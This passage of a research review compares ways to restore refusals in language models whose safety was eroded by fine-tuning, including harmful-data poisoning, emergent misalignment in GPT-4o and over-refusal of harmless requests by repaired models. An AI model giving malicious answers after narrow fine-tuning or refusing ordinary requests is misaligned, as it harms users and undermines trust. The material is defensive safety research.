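How much this matters depends on who does the repair. A company that runs its own fine-tuning knows which format it used and can repair the model in the same one. The study is about someone who downloads a tuned model or a dataset from a stranger and can't know how the harm was put in. RESTA's good results in its original paper offer that person little reassurance. Retraining doesn't necessarily preserve more of what fine-tuning taught than editing does, since soft-SFT lowered the SQL score by at least a third in every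 row of the table.

### Distilling from two teachers

ROPD, or routing-based on-policy distillation, is the researchers' answer to this. Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to each possible next word. ROPD uses two teachers, both frozen. The original aligned model teaches the student how to respond to harmful requests, and the damaged model teaches it the task. The student starts as a copy of the damaged model. For each position t in a training example, the target is

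q(t) = the aligned model's probabilities, if the request is harmful
q(t) = the damaged model's probabilities, if the example comes from the task

To save work, ROPD compares the student with the teacher on only the 50 most likely words and lumps the rest together. If p is the student's probability and q the teacher's, the error at each position is

Σ q(v) log[q(v)/p(v)] + q_rest log[q_rest/p_rest]

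where the sum runs over those 50 words. On task examples the error starts near zero, because student and teacher are still identical. It grows only if learning to refuse begins to disturb the task, and training then pushes the student back. RESTA and Safe LoRA have no such check.

With repairs in the chat format, ROPD kept Llama-2's SQL scores at 0.596 to 0.626, with attack success rates of 2.1% to 2.4%, whichever format the damage had used. The corresponding ranges were 0.696 to 0.716 and 6.6% to 11.1% for Qwen, and 0.670 to 0.689 and 5.1% to 5.6% for Gemma. The other tasks gave similar results. On dialogue summaries, for example, Llama-2's score went from 0.431 to 0.430 while its attack success rate fell from 61.1% to 1.6%.

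ROPD lost performance when it used the plain format to repair damage done in the custom one. Llama-2 fell from 0.608 to 0.489, Qwen from 0.684 to 0.563, and Gemma by about a third, from 0.706 to 0.463. More training data didn't solve the mismatch. When the damage was in the chat format and the repair in the plain one, the attack success rate in the chat format was still 26.0% after training on 6,500 examples.

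The task teacher contributes less to ROPD's success than its design suggests. In a test with the plain format on both sides, removing it lowered Llama-2's SQL score from 0.607 to 0.563, a real loss but much smaller than the collapses in the table. The test didn't cover mismatched formats, where a task teacher might matter more. Replacing the damaged task teacher with a model trained on clean SQL data raised the score to 0.692, well above the damaged model's own 0.603. But that requires another training run, and a customer who had clean data from the start would have less need of a repair.

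A repaired model also has to work when users change the system prompt. Guo and his co-authors repaired Llama-2 models in the chat format and tested them in the plain one. The attack success rate rose from 2.4% to 19.7% with ROPD, from 6.3% to 24.1% with RESTA and from 30.9% to 42.3% with rollback. They conclude that every repair depends on the prompt, but the original aligned model's rate also rose, from 1.7% in the chat format to 18.6% in the plain one. Most of the increase for ROPD and RESTA is therefore a weakness that Llama-2 had before fine-tuning, and restoring the aligned model's behaviour restores it too. The methods differ more clearly in their SQL scores. After the change of format, ROPD's model still scored 0.598, while RESTA's dropped from 0.600 to 0.351 and rollback's from 0.588 to 0.297.

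ROPD is retraining, though, so it needs the computation that weight edits were supposed to avoid. It requires examples of the customer's task, runs two extra models alongside the student, and must be repeated for each tuned model. For Gemma-2 on shell commands it took 15.7 minutes, compared with 12.1 for RESTA and 117.9 for rollback, whose search for weights runs slowly on an ordinary processor. ROPD and RESTA take about as long on one job, but RESTA's time goes into making the safety vector, and Bhardwaj and colleagues used one vector for all five of their tasks. A provider that always uses the same model and format could make the vector once for a thousand jobs, whereas ROPD would need about 260 hours.

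## The case that both costs can be avoided

*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a repair that would need much less compute than ROPD, about 20 GPU-hours for a thousand models, and would cause almost no loss of task performance. Such repairs are based on the idea that fine-tuning overrides a model's refusals without erasing them, so a repair only has to reactivate them and a very small change may be enough. On this view, retraining on a thousand refusals harms a skill because the training continues long after safety has returned.

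### One safety example

The repair trains a fine-tuned model for ten epochs on a single harmful request paired with a refusal. With only one example, this takes ten small weight updates.

To choose the example, Zhang and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests and had Llama-2-7b-Chat write a refusal to each. Their selection method works on two levels. The inner level trains the tuned model on a candidate example s, producing a repaired model R(s). The outer level looks for the candidate that minimises

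average over harmful requests of D(aligned ‖ R(s)) + average over task examples of D(tuned ‖ R(s))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two models' next-word probabilities are. The best example makes the model treat harmful requests as the aligned model would, while leaving its behaviour on the task as it was. ROPD has the same two goals but trains on them directly for every model. Here they only decide which example to use. The choice was "How can I bypass system security checks?", with the answer "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines."

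The main comparison uses Llama-2-7b-Chat, fine-tuned to write SQL queries. It includes three defences that act during training. BackdoorAlign puts a secret phrase in front of its safety examples, so that the phrase later triggers safe behaviour. ConstrainedSFT limits how much training can change the first few words of an answer, and STAR-DSS assesses safety word by word. The SQL score measures how many words a query shares with the reference query, and the MT-bench score is GPT-4's average grade out of 10 for answers to 80 open-ended questions.

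| Method | Attack success rate (%) | SQL score | MMLU (%) | MT-bench | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.0 | 14.9 | 45.8 | 7.16 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.4 | 99.4 | 45.8 | 7.15 | – |
| Vaccine | 14.6 | 99.4 | 45.1 | 7.08 | 1.09 |
| BackdoorAlign | 6.9 | 91.5 | 43.2 | 6.82 | 0.21 |
| Lisa | 12.0 | 94.3 | 44.6 | 6.80 | 0.20 |
| Antidote | 10.8 | 92.5 | 44.1 | 6.91 | 0.04 |
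| Rollback | 2.1 | 96.8 | 44.9 | 7.05 | 1.33 |
| ConstrainedSFT | 3.3 | 98.5 | 45.3 | 7.12 | 0.25 |
| STAR-DSS | 0.0 | 99.0 | 45.7 | 7.15 | 2.45 |
| One safety example | 0.0 | 99.4 | 45.8 | 7.16 | 0.02 |

STAR-DSS also restored safety with almost no harm to the task, but it took more than 120 times as much computation. Antidote took nearly as little computation as the one-example repair but did much worse on every other measure. The repair gave similar results on GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, where the researchers used ten examples, OpenAI's minimum. The attack success rate fell from 12.4% to 0%, and the SQL score went from 100.0 to 99.8.

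An attack success rate of 15.4% indicates fairly mild damage, and a score that counts shared words can be high even when one wrong name makes a query fail. A harder test by Zhang and colleagues avoids both problems. They fine-tuned three other models on GSM8K's mathematics problems mixed with 100 harmful examples, then repaired them in the same way.

| Model | Attack success rate: aligned / tuned / repaired (%) | GSM8K accuracy: tuned / repaired (%) |
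|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5 / 93.6 / 0.0 | 84.7 / 84.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23.6 / 97.0 / 17.3 | 51.2 / 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1 / 96.4 / 10.0 | 80.3 / 80.2 |

The repair never lowered scores by more than 0.3 points on SQL and dialogue summaries, either. It worked about as well after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples as on 100. It even worked when an attacker had included the repair's own question in the fine-tuning data with a harmful answer, lowering the attack success rate on Llama from 95.8% to 0%.

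However, "fully recovered" means only that a model is about as safe as it was before fine-tuning. After recovery, Mistral still complied with about one harmful request in six, and Qwen with one in ten, roughly the same rates as before fine-tuning. One example can restore the safety a model had, but a provider whose aligned model was not very safe to begin with will still have that problem.

### Why one example might be enough

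*Safety at One Shot* starts its explanation with the gradient of a safety example, the change to the weights that would make its refusal more likely. Although this gradient could have thousands of independent directions in a large weight matrix, the 20 largest held 92% of its energy (the sum of its squared singular values) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 86% to 95% in the other three open models.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the main gradient directions from one chosen safety example with those from the whole set. This comparison is more informative than the number of directions in one example's gradient, because a single short example tends to produce few directions whatever its subject. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the chosen example scored between 0.85 and 0.94. Different refusals therefore seem to push the weights in much the same way, which would make additional refusals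 largely redundant. In the team's tests, adding more safety examples improved safety little and began to lower task performance.

They also describe the safety directions as nearly opposite to the harmful gradient, so that one update would cancel the other. Their evidence for this is weaker, because the measurements they report compare safety gradients with each other, not with harmful gradients.

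A theorem in the paper supports the speed of the repair. If the curvature of the safety error has effective rank r, meaning that roughly r directions matter, then the number of training steps needed is at most proportional to

r × (ℓ/μ) × log(starting error / target error)

where ℓ is the largest curvature and μ describes how steeply the error falls towards its minimum. The number of parameters doesn't appear. The theorem assumes a low rank rather than proving it, but the experiments agree with it, since Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten epochs.

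Independent work supports the idea that refusals survive fine-tuning. In their study of harmless Alpaca data, Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples. They also cut the attack success rate by 50% without changing any weights, by starting the model's answer with words typical of a refusal. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a method that needs no training. It computes the direction in the aligned model's internal representations that is associated with refusing, then writes that direction into the tuned model's weights.

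### Realigning a broadly misaligned model

OpenAI found an equally quick recovery from a different kind of damage, emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. GPT-4o, for example, began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained this model again on secure code. After 35 steps, using about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. When they instead trained it on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, 0.5% of its answers were misaligned after the same number of steps.

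None of these examples contained a refusal. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to "persona features", directions in the model's internal representations that correspond to characters such as a toxic or sarcastic speaker. Training on insecure code strengthens these features, and training on ordinary good answers weakens them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues later found similar features in four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Suppressing a single feature while a misaligned model was running brought its rate of misaligned answers close to that of the original model. Strengthening one in an aligned model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

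These experiments are good evidence that a repair can be small, but little evidence of how much it would harm performance on a customer's task. The only skill GPT-4o had learned from its fine-tuning was writing insecure code, which nobody wanted to keep. The recovery was also incomplete. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour hadn't returned to their original levels after 180 steps, and the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that light fine-tuning will cure other forms of misalignment.

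### How well the one-example result holds up

The 0.02 GPU-hours reported in *Safety at One Shot* cover only the ten updates. Zhang and colleagues give no figure for the search that chose the example, which needs harmful requests, task data and repeated training. This omission matters little, because even training on all 256 candidates one by one would take about five GPU-hours, plus the time to test the results. A provider can also use the same example for every model, so five GPU-hours spread across 1,000 jobs would add 18 seconds of GPU time to each.

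The search may not be necessary. A general example, the question "How can I cause damage?" with a one-line refusal, lowered a Llama-2 model's attack success rate from 95.2% to 0.3%. More specific examples were less reliable. A refusal to write malware left the rate at 16.4%, and a refusal about financial advice left it at 15.2%.

Over-refusal is a more serious gap, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test the repaired models on harmless requests that sound dangerous. There is reason to expect the models to refuse too many of them. The reasoning model that Xie and her co-authors trained on ten harmful requests answered fewer than half of the harmless XSTest prompts. A single harmful request is no better than ten for teaching a model to tell harmful requests from ones that only sound harmful.

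One of the alternative examples in *Safety at One Shot* adds to the suspicion. It pairs "Tell me something bad" with "I don't understand what you're asking for", and it reduced the attack success rate to zero on both Llama models. That answer doesn't mention harm, so the models may have learned to deflect requests more generally. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding the 20 main safety directions, multiplied by a strength α, directly to the weights. This worked well with α between about 1.0 and 1.2, but above 1.2 task performance fell rapidly because the model refused harmless requests. The unchanged MT-bench score rules out wholesale refusal of ordinary questions after the ten-step repair, but the model could still refuse legitimate questions from a chemistry teacher or a locksmith.

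A test by another group also contradicts the claim that the repair has no costs. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) applied the repair to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning each on 12 datasets. The average harmful score on BeaverTails fell from 22.4% to 0.7% for Llama and from 19.2% to 4.9% for Qwen. But average task performance also fell, from 69.3% to 54.0% for Llama and from 73.0% to 66.6% for Qwen. Fine-tuning had added 21.6 points to Llama's average task performance, and the repair removed 15.3 of them.

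The losses were very uneven, as these results for some of the datasets show.

| Dataset | Llama: tuned / repaired (%) | Qwen: tuned / repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 87.2 / 87.2 | 88.4 / 88.5 |
| ARC (school science) | 86.6 / 18.8 | 91.3 / 91.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 89.4 / 87.0 | 93.2 / 58.0 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 77.4 / 55.9 | 54.8 / 23.7 |
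| OpenHermes (open-ended instructions) | 54.9 / 16.4 | 57.2 / 54.6 |
| Dolly (open-ended instructions) | 37.8 / 16.9 | 35.6 / 33.8 |

Llama's losses on open-ended instructions are what one would expect if refusals had spread to harmless requests. Its collapse on ARC, a multiple-choice test, is harder to explain that way, especially as Qwen lost nothing there. Aliev and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and may not have found its best settings. Even so, the repair doesn't reliably preserve performance. It lost no points on three tasks when its designers tested it, but Aliev and colleagues found that it removed most of a model's skill on others. The repair takes few enough resources that a provider could try it first, test the model on the customer's task and on harmless requests, and discard the result if either score drops.

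### A separate safety network

Aliev and colleagues' method, HyperSafe, leaves the tuned weights unchanged. It attaches a small side network that reads the model's internal representations of each prompt and gives a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful). A prompt that scores above 0.5 gets a refusal. Any other prompt goes to the tuned model, which answers exactly as it would have without the defence.

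Training a new side network for every customer would bring back the recurring computation. HyperSafe instead uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. HyperSafe fine-tunes a base model on 18 datasets, trains a side network for each resulting model, and trains the hypernetwork to predict those side networks from the models' internal representations. To get a side network for a new customer's model, the provider runs 50 prompts from the customer's field through that model and then runs the hypernetwork once. The side network adds 3% to 4% to the model's parameters.

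On the 12 datasets, HyperSafe lowered the average harmful score to 0.1% for both models. Average task performance was 68.5% for Llama and 72.8% for Qwen, less than a percentage point below the fine-tuned models. On the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard test set, HyperSafe let none through, while Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter general-purpose safety filter, let through 6.5%.

The remaining losses probably come from over-refusal, since the side network can only affect an answer by blocking it. Llama's accuracy on sorting news stories fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, which suggests that it refused to classify a few per cent of ordinary stories. The provider also must retrain the hypernetwork for each new base model. The protection suits a hosted service better than a published model, because anyone who has the files can delete the side network.

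### Repairing a model while compressing it

Q-realign restores safety during quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 16, to save memory and make the model run faster. The rounding introduces small errors, and modern methods learn scaling and clipping settings that keep those errors from affecting the output. Tan and colleagues choose these settings to restore safety as well.

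They first looked at how harmful and harmless requests differ inside an aligned model. In its middle and later layers, the representations of the two kinds form clearly separate groups. Fine-tuning moves the groups together and scatters the harmful one. To describe the original separation, the researchers train a probe for each layer of the aligned model. The probe is a linear classifier that takes the layer's representation h, averaged over the words of the prompt, and computes

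score = v·h + b

where v and b are numbers it learns from 500 harmless and 500 harmful prompts. A positive score means harmful. The probes were more than 90% accurate at every layer.

Q-realign then quantises the tuned model layer by layer, using 50 harmless and 150 harmful prompts. For each layer it looks for the settings that minimise

harmless prompts: ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²
harmful prompts: λ log(1 + exp(−(v·ĥ + b)))

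Here Ŵ and ĥ are the quantised weights and representation, and λ sets the importance of safety. The term for harmless prompts keeps the layer's output close to what it was before compression. The term for harmful prompts pushes their representations back to the harmful side of the probe's boundary. A harmful prompt with a score of −2 adds 2.13 to the error before weighting by λ, while one with a score of +2 adds only 0.13, so this term acts almost entirely on harmful prompts whose representations fine-tuning has moved to the harmless side. The method needs harmful prompts but no example refusals.

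The table gives harmful scores for Llama-2-7b-Chat after fine-tuning on Alpaca mixed with different shares of harmful data. PTST is the defence that only changes the system prompt.

| Harmful share | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning (%) | 3.1 | 40.4 | 44.2 | 48.1 | 51.0 | 37.34 |
| Safe LoRA (%) | 2.5 | 36.7 | 34.0 | 38.1 | 41.0 | 30.46 |
| Panacea (%) | 2.1 | 12.9 | 21.4 | 34.2 | 41.4 | 22.38 |
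| Lisa (%) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 16.9 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 14.57 |
| PTST (%) | 1.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 19.6 | 12.73 |
| Q-realign (%) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 7.64 |

Panacea looks like a strong defence when 5% of the customer's data is harmful, but at 20% it does no better than Safe LoRA. Over the same range, Lisa's harmful score doubles and PTST's rises by eight points, while Q-realign's rises by only three. Q-realign's smaller rise may be because its probes come from the aligned model, so harmful examples in the customer's data can't distort the pattern it is meant to restore.

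Average task performance was 47.2%, compared with 47.9% for plain fine-tuning, but Tan and colleagues measured it with MMLU, which tests knowledge that Alpaca isn't meant to teach. Their results for specific tasks are more relevant to a customer. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, accuracy on film reviews fell from 94.1% to 93.0% and the harmful score fell from 56.5% to 12.7%; on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 27.3% to 26.6% and the harmful score fell from 21.5% to 3.5%. With Alpaca, Gemma-2-9B lost 2.3 points of accuracy and Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.5, and both ended with harmful scores below 6%. Compression alone may account for some of these losses, since the researchers didn't compress the models that used other defences.

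A low harmful score can also mean that the repair has damaged the model. When Tan and colleagues used only harmful prompts, without the term that preserves behaviour on harmless ones, the score fell sharply because the model had stopped producing coherent text. Compressing both weights and representations to 4 bits had a similar effect, with a harmful score of 2.9% but accuracy down to 28.4%. At 8 bits the method works well on the models they tested, which had at most nine billion parameters. They didn't measure over-refusal, and with only 50 harmless prompts to protect normal behaviour, the repaired model could easily refuse requests that merely sound dangerous.

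### Blocking changes that would disturb other abilities

A provider that wants to keep training on plenty of safety data can try to remove the harmful side effects from each update. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this with reinforcement learning. They run 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the model before safety training and record the inputs that reach each layer. If these inputs are the columns of a matrix K and safety training changes the layer's weights from W to W + Δ, the layer's output on them becomes

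(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK

A safety update Δ leaves the output for the recorded inputs K unchanged if ΔK = 0, which means that Δ lies in the null space of K. The method therefore finds the directions in which the recorded inputs have almost no component and projects every safety update onto them.

Suppose a layer has one output and two weights, and every general input is a multiple of (1, 0). A safety update of (3, 4) would change the output for the input (1, 0) by 3. The projection reduces the update to (0, 4), which leaves that output unchanged. If a harmful request produces the input (0.6, 0.8), the full update changes its output by 5 and the projected one by 3.2, so almost two-thirds of the safety effect remains. But if the harmful request had also produced (1, 0), the projected update would have no effect on it. The method can work only to the extent that harmful requests produce different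 inputs to the model's layers than general requests do.

In practice there seems to be enough difference. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 13.8% to 0.5%. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 82.0% on GSM8K and stayed at 71.7% on MMLU. W-DOOR, a competing method, made the model equally safe on HarmBench but reduced its GSM8K accuracy to 57.9%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also became much safer and kept its mathematical ability, though its score on AlpacaEval, which rates answers to general instructions, fell from 96.2% to 93.2%.

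The projection takes little computation. Each step was 5% to 8% slower than the same reinforcement learning without protection, and about a fifth faster than GRPO with its usual penalty for moving away from the original model. But a single step on Qwen took 102 seconds, so a hundred steps would take almost three hours. The trade-off between safety and general ability also remains. When Niu and colleagues recorded more general examples, or treated fewer directions as free to change, the model kept more of its general ability but became less safe.

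Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, apply a similar idea to ordinary supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Their method, OGPSA, protects the error on a few small reference datasets instead of the outputs of each layer. For a small change Δθ to the model's weights, the error Lᵢ on reference dataset i changes by approximately

Lᵢ(θ + Δθ) − Lᵢ(θ) ≈ gᵢ·Δθ

where gᵢ is the gradient of that error. The change is close to zero if Δθ is at right angles to gᵢ. OGPSA therefore subtracts from the safety gradient g the parts that point along the reference gradients:

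g becomes g − Σⱼ (g·uⱼ)uⱼ

The uⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the reference gradients. Two datasets of about 200 examples each, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, were enough.

The table compares OGPSA with plain supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 safety examples and with the older remedy of mixing in 10,000 general examples. StrongReject measures how well a model resists harmful requests, IFEval how well it follows precise instructions, and SimpleQA how well it answers short factual questions. Higher scores are better on all three.

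| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: StrongReject / IFEval / SimpleQA | Llama-3.1-8B: StrongReject / IFEval / SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 / 64.3 / 3.3 | 56.6 / 67.3 / 1.9 |
| Safety data | 90.5 / 57.3 / 0.8 | 97.3 / 57.1 / 0.7 |
| Safety and general data | 70.4 / 53.4 / 3.5 | 71.4 / 58.6 / 3.5 |
| Safety data with OGPSA | 87.4 / 63.0 / 3.6 | 94.8 / 60.3 / 2.9 |

OGPSA kept nearly all of the added safety, whereas mixing in general data lost almost half of it on Qwen and more on Llama. OGPSA also recovered most of Qwen's lost ability to follow instructions, but less than a third of Llama's. Training with OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for safety data alone and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in. Sun and colleagues say their guarantee is only local, holding for small steps and the chosen reference data, and the reference gradients go out of date as the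 weights change. In a DPO run, SimpleQA ended at 3.4% when they recomputed these gradients every five steps, but at 1.5%, no better than with no protection, when they computed them only once.

Both studies made general-purpose models safer, but neither repaired a model that a customer had fine-tuned. To do that, a provider would have to include the customer's own examples in the protected data, because the protection doesn't extend far beyond the examples it is built from. When Sun and colleagues used only helpfulness data as a reference, the model's SimpleQA score fell from 3.3% to 1.9%. With truthfulness data the score was 3.2%, but the model became worse at following instructions. For an insurer's classifier, the provider would have to build the protection from insurance claims, and it would have to repeat that work and the safety training for every customer.

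## Can safety and task skill be separated in the weights?

If a small change to the weights can make the model safer without disturbing what it learned from the customer's data, a provider can restore safety in a few updates, with very little computation or loss of task performance. If safety and skill depend on the same weights in the same way, restoring safety has to remove some of the skill, and a provider who wants to keep it must train the model further on the customer's task, as ROPD does. The arguments over computation and task performance therefore both depend on how a model stores safety and skill.

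### What a small repair does to the task

Suppose fine-tuning has left a model with weights θ, and L(θ) is its error on the customer's task. A repair then moves the weights by s. For a small s, the task error changes by approximately

L(θ + s) − L(θ) ≈ g·s + ½ sᵀHs

Here g is the gradient of the task error and H is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes in each direction. If the repair is one ordinary training step on safety data, then s = −ηq, where q is the gradient of the safety error and η is the learning rate. The change in task error becomes

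−η(g·q) + ½η² qᵀHq

The first-order term depends on the overlap between the two gradients, g and q. If they point in similar directions, a step that improves safety also improves task performance. If they point in opposing directions, the step reduces task performance, and if they are at right angles, the first-order term is zero. The second-order term depends on how sharply the task error curves along the direction of the repair.

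Fine-tuning pushes g towards zero, because training converges only when no small change to the weights would reduce the task error further. The first-order term is then close to zero whatever the direction of the repair. The rest of the increase in task error grows with the square of the repair's length, so a short repair adds little error, and doubling its length quadruples that increase.

In an invented example, a task has two weights, a and b, measured from their trained values, and its error is ½(100a² + b²). A step of 0.1 along a raises the error by 0.5, while the same step along b raises it by 0.005. A step ten times longer raises the error a hundred times as much, by 50 along a and 0.5 along b. A repair could therefore restore safety with little loss of task skill even if both depend on the same weights, as long as the step is short or goes in a direction where the task error is nearly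 flat.

Zhang and colleagues argue that safety gradients occupy only a few directions. This doesn't settle the question, because a repair in a single direction could still go along a rather than b. The formula also has limits. Many fine-tuning runs stop before they converge, which leaves some of the first-order term, and the approximation may fail for a large edit such as RESTA's.

Restoring safety can barely change a model's error on a task but still lower its score, which is what a customer usually cares about. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained LoRA add-ons on task examples mixed with harmful ones, then restored refusals by deleting the largest directions of each update. On average, the repaired models kept 98% of the improvement in the probability they assigned to correct answers, but only 28% of the improvement in ROUGE-L, which measures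 how closely the text they write matches a reference answer.

### Four theorems about the trade-off

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, proved four theorems about fine-tuning with one of two safeguards. The first adds safety data to the training objective and multiplies the error on those data by a strength λ. The second keeps the weights within a distance ε of the aligned model. The theorems for the first safeguard assume a substitute safety dataset, because providers often lack the data that the developer originally used for safety training.

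Chen and colleagues put a limit on two gaps for each safeguard. The safety gap is how far the model's error on the original safety data exceeds the lowest possible error, and the task gap is the same quantity for the customer's data.

| Safeguard | Upper limit on the safety gap | Upper limit on the task gap |
|---|---|---|
| Added safety data, strength λ | Shrinks as λ grows and as the substitute data come to resemble the original | λ × Σ p(x) D(safe answers to x ‖ task answers to x), summed over inputs x found in both datasets |
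| Weights within ε of the aligned model | The aligned model's own gap + Kε | The aligned model's own gap − ‖g‖²/(2M) |

In the table, p(x) is how often input x occurs in the safety data, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers. K describes how steeply the safety error can rise near the aligned model. The task gradient at the aligned model is g, and M is a limit on the curvature of the task error.

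These are all upper limits on how bad the result can get. A real model may do much better, so none of them proves that improving safety must reduce task performance. With added safety data, the limit on the task gap is zero when the two datasets share no inputs. For example, the theorem allows no task loss if an insurer's claims never appear among the safety prompts. Now suppose claims describing arson or poisoning make up 1% of the safety prompts, and the divergence between the desired answers is 2. With λ at 0.5, the task gap can't exceed 0.5 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.01.

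This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that the model can represent the desired answers and that training finds the best possible weights. Their proof compares the trained model with one that gives the task's answer to every task input and the safe answer to every other input in the safety data. If one set of weights can do both, safety and skill aren't competing for weights in the first place. The insurer therefore can't use the theorem to predict whether a limited amount of training on refusals will disturb its classifier.

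The limit on the task gap for the distance safeguard also requires ε to be at least ‖g‖/M, because its proof takes a step of that length towards the task. For a smaller ε, the same argument guarantees an improvement of only ε‖g‖ − Mε²/2, which shrinks to zero as the provider tightens the safeguard and leaves the weights less room to change.

Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama-2-7B and did not test refusals. They aligned the model on Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, and treated those as the safety data. They then fine-tuned with LoRA on general instructions, code changes or reasoning problems. As they raised λ from 0.1 to 0.9, the error on Orca fell and the error on the new task rose. Code changes, which look least like Orca's instructions, had the smallest task gap, as the theorem would suggest. Holding the weights near the aligned model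 preserved the old behaviour but left a larger task gap than adding data did. The results are reasonable evidence about forgetting one kind of instruction while learning another, but refusal of harmful requests, such as one for a bomb recipe, may not behave the same way.

A theorem from Xue and Mirzasoleiman does allow for interference, and it shows that training on one task can damage another even when the two are completely separate. In their linear model, the old task and the safety task depend on orthogonal input directions, yet full fine-tuning on safety erases the old task. The safety data contain a little random noise along the old task's directions. Because that noise is unrelated to the right answer, training gradually removes the weights that respond to it, which are the same weights the old task needs.

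LoRA can prevent this because its few directions go to the safety task first. If safety needs rank k, the provider trains at rank r, and the old task is spread over roughly d directions, then the error on the old task is at most about

C × (r − k)/d

where C is the error of a model that has learned nothing. Only the spare rank does harm. If safety needs one direction and the provider uses rank 8, the limit is 6% of C for an old task with a d of 118.5, and 45% for one with a d of 15.5. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used both values of d in their simulations. At 1.2, the lowest value they tried, no choice of rank preserved both tasks. So even in a model built to have perfect separation, the damage depends on how long training runs and how much freedom it has.

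### Searching for a safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for this separation in five Llama and Qwen models with between one and seven billion parameters. They subtracted each model's pre-trained weights from its aligned weights, the same difference Safe LoRA relies on, and ranked the directions of change in each matrix by size. In other runs, they made the difference more specific to safety by training the pre-trained model only on safe answers from BeaverTails.

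If the top directions hold safety, a larger share of a harmful update than of a useful one should lie in them. Fine-tuning on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples produced updates with about the same share in those directions.

They also fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and kept only the part of the update that lay in a chosen set of directions. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy was measured on GSM8K, and GPT-4o-mini graded harmfulness from 1 to 5.

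| Share of directions kept | None | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, top alignment directions (%) | 61 | 63 | 64 | 65 | 68 | 69 | 73 |
| Accuracy, random directions (%) | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 | 65 | 68 | 73 |
| Harmfulness, top alignment directions | 1.47 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.69 | 1.76 | 1.83 | 1.99 |
| Harmfulness, random directions | 1.47 | 1.45 | 1.50 | 1.57 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 1.99 |

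With half of the top alignment directions, the model kept 4 of the 12 points of accuracy it had gained and 42% of the added harmfulness. With half of the random directions, it kept 3 points and 19%. Changes along the alignment directions seem to have large effects, whether good or bad. Ponkshe and colleagues also tried removing those directions, but this worked less well than removing random ones, because accuracy fell faster while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

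The researchers also tested whether safety lies in some other set of directions by comparing the main directions of the updates with one another. If safety had its own region, the updates from harmful training and alignment should overlap the most, because both change safety, though in opposite ways. The useful and harmful updates overlapped more than those two did. In the models trained only on safe answers, the mathematics update overlapped with the safety update more than the harmful update did. The pattern held in individual layers and in a model trained for safety with DPO alone.

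This is the best direct evidence against projecting whole updates, but it has two weaknesses. Fine-tuning did only mild damage (harmfulness in the Qwen models stayed near 2 on a scale of 5), so even a good edit had little harm to remove. Training a pre-trained model on safe answers probably also teaches it how to answer questions, so the "safety" update would contain a lot of general skill.

Ponkshe and colleagues found the same overlap in the models' internal representations. Harmful prompts from two datasets were sometimes no more similar to each other than to mathematics problems. This is compatible with the results in Q-realign, where probes distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with more than 90% accuracy. Two groups of points can spread widely along the same ten axes, with one group shifted slightly to the left. They score as similar on a measure of overlap, but a single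 boundary can still separate them. A method that only needs to recognise harmful prompts can therefore work even if a method that deletes a subspace can't.

### Why safe directions don't stay safe

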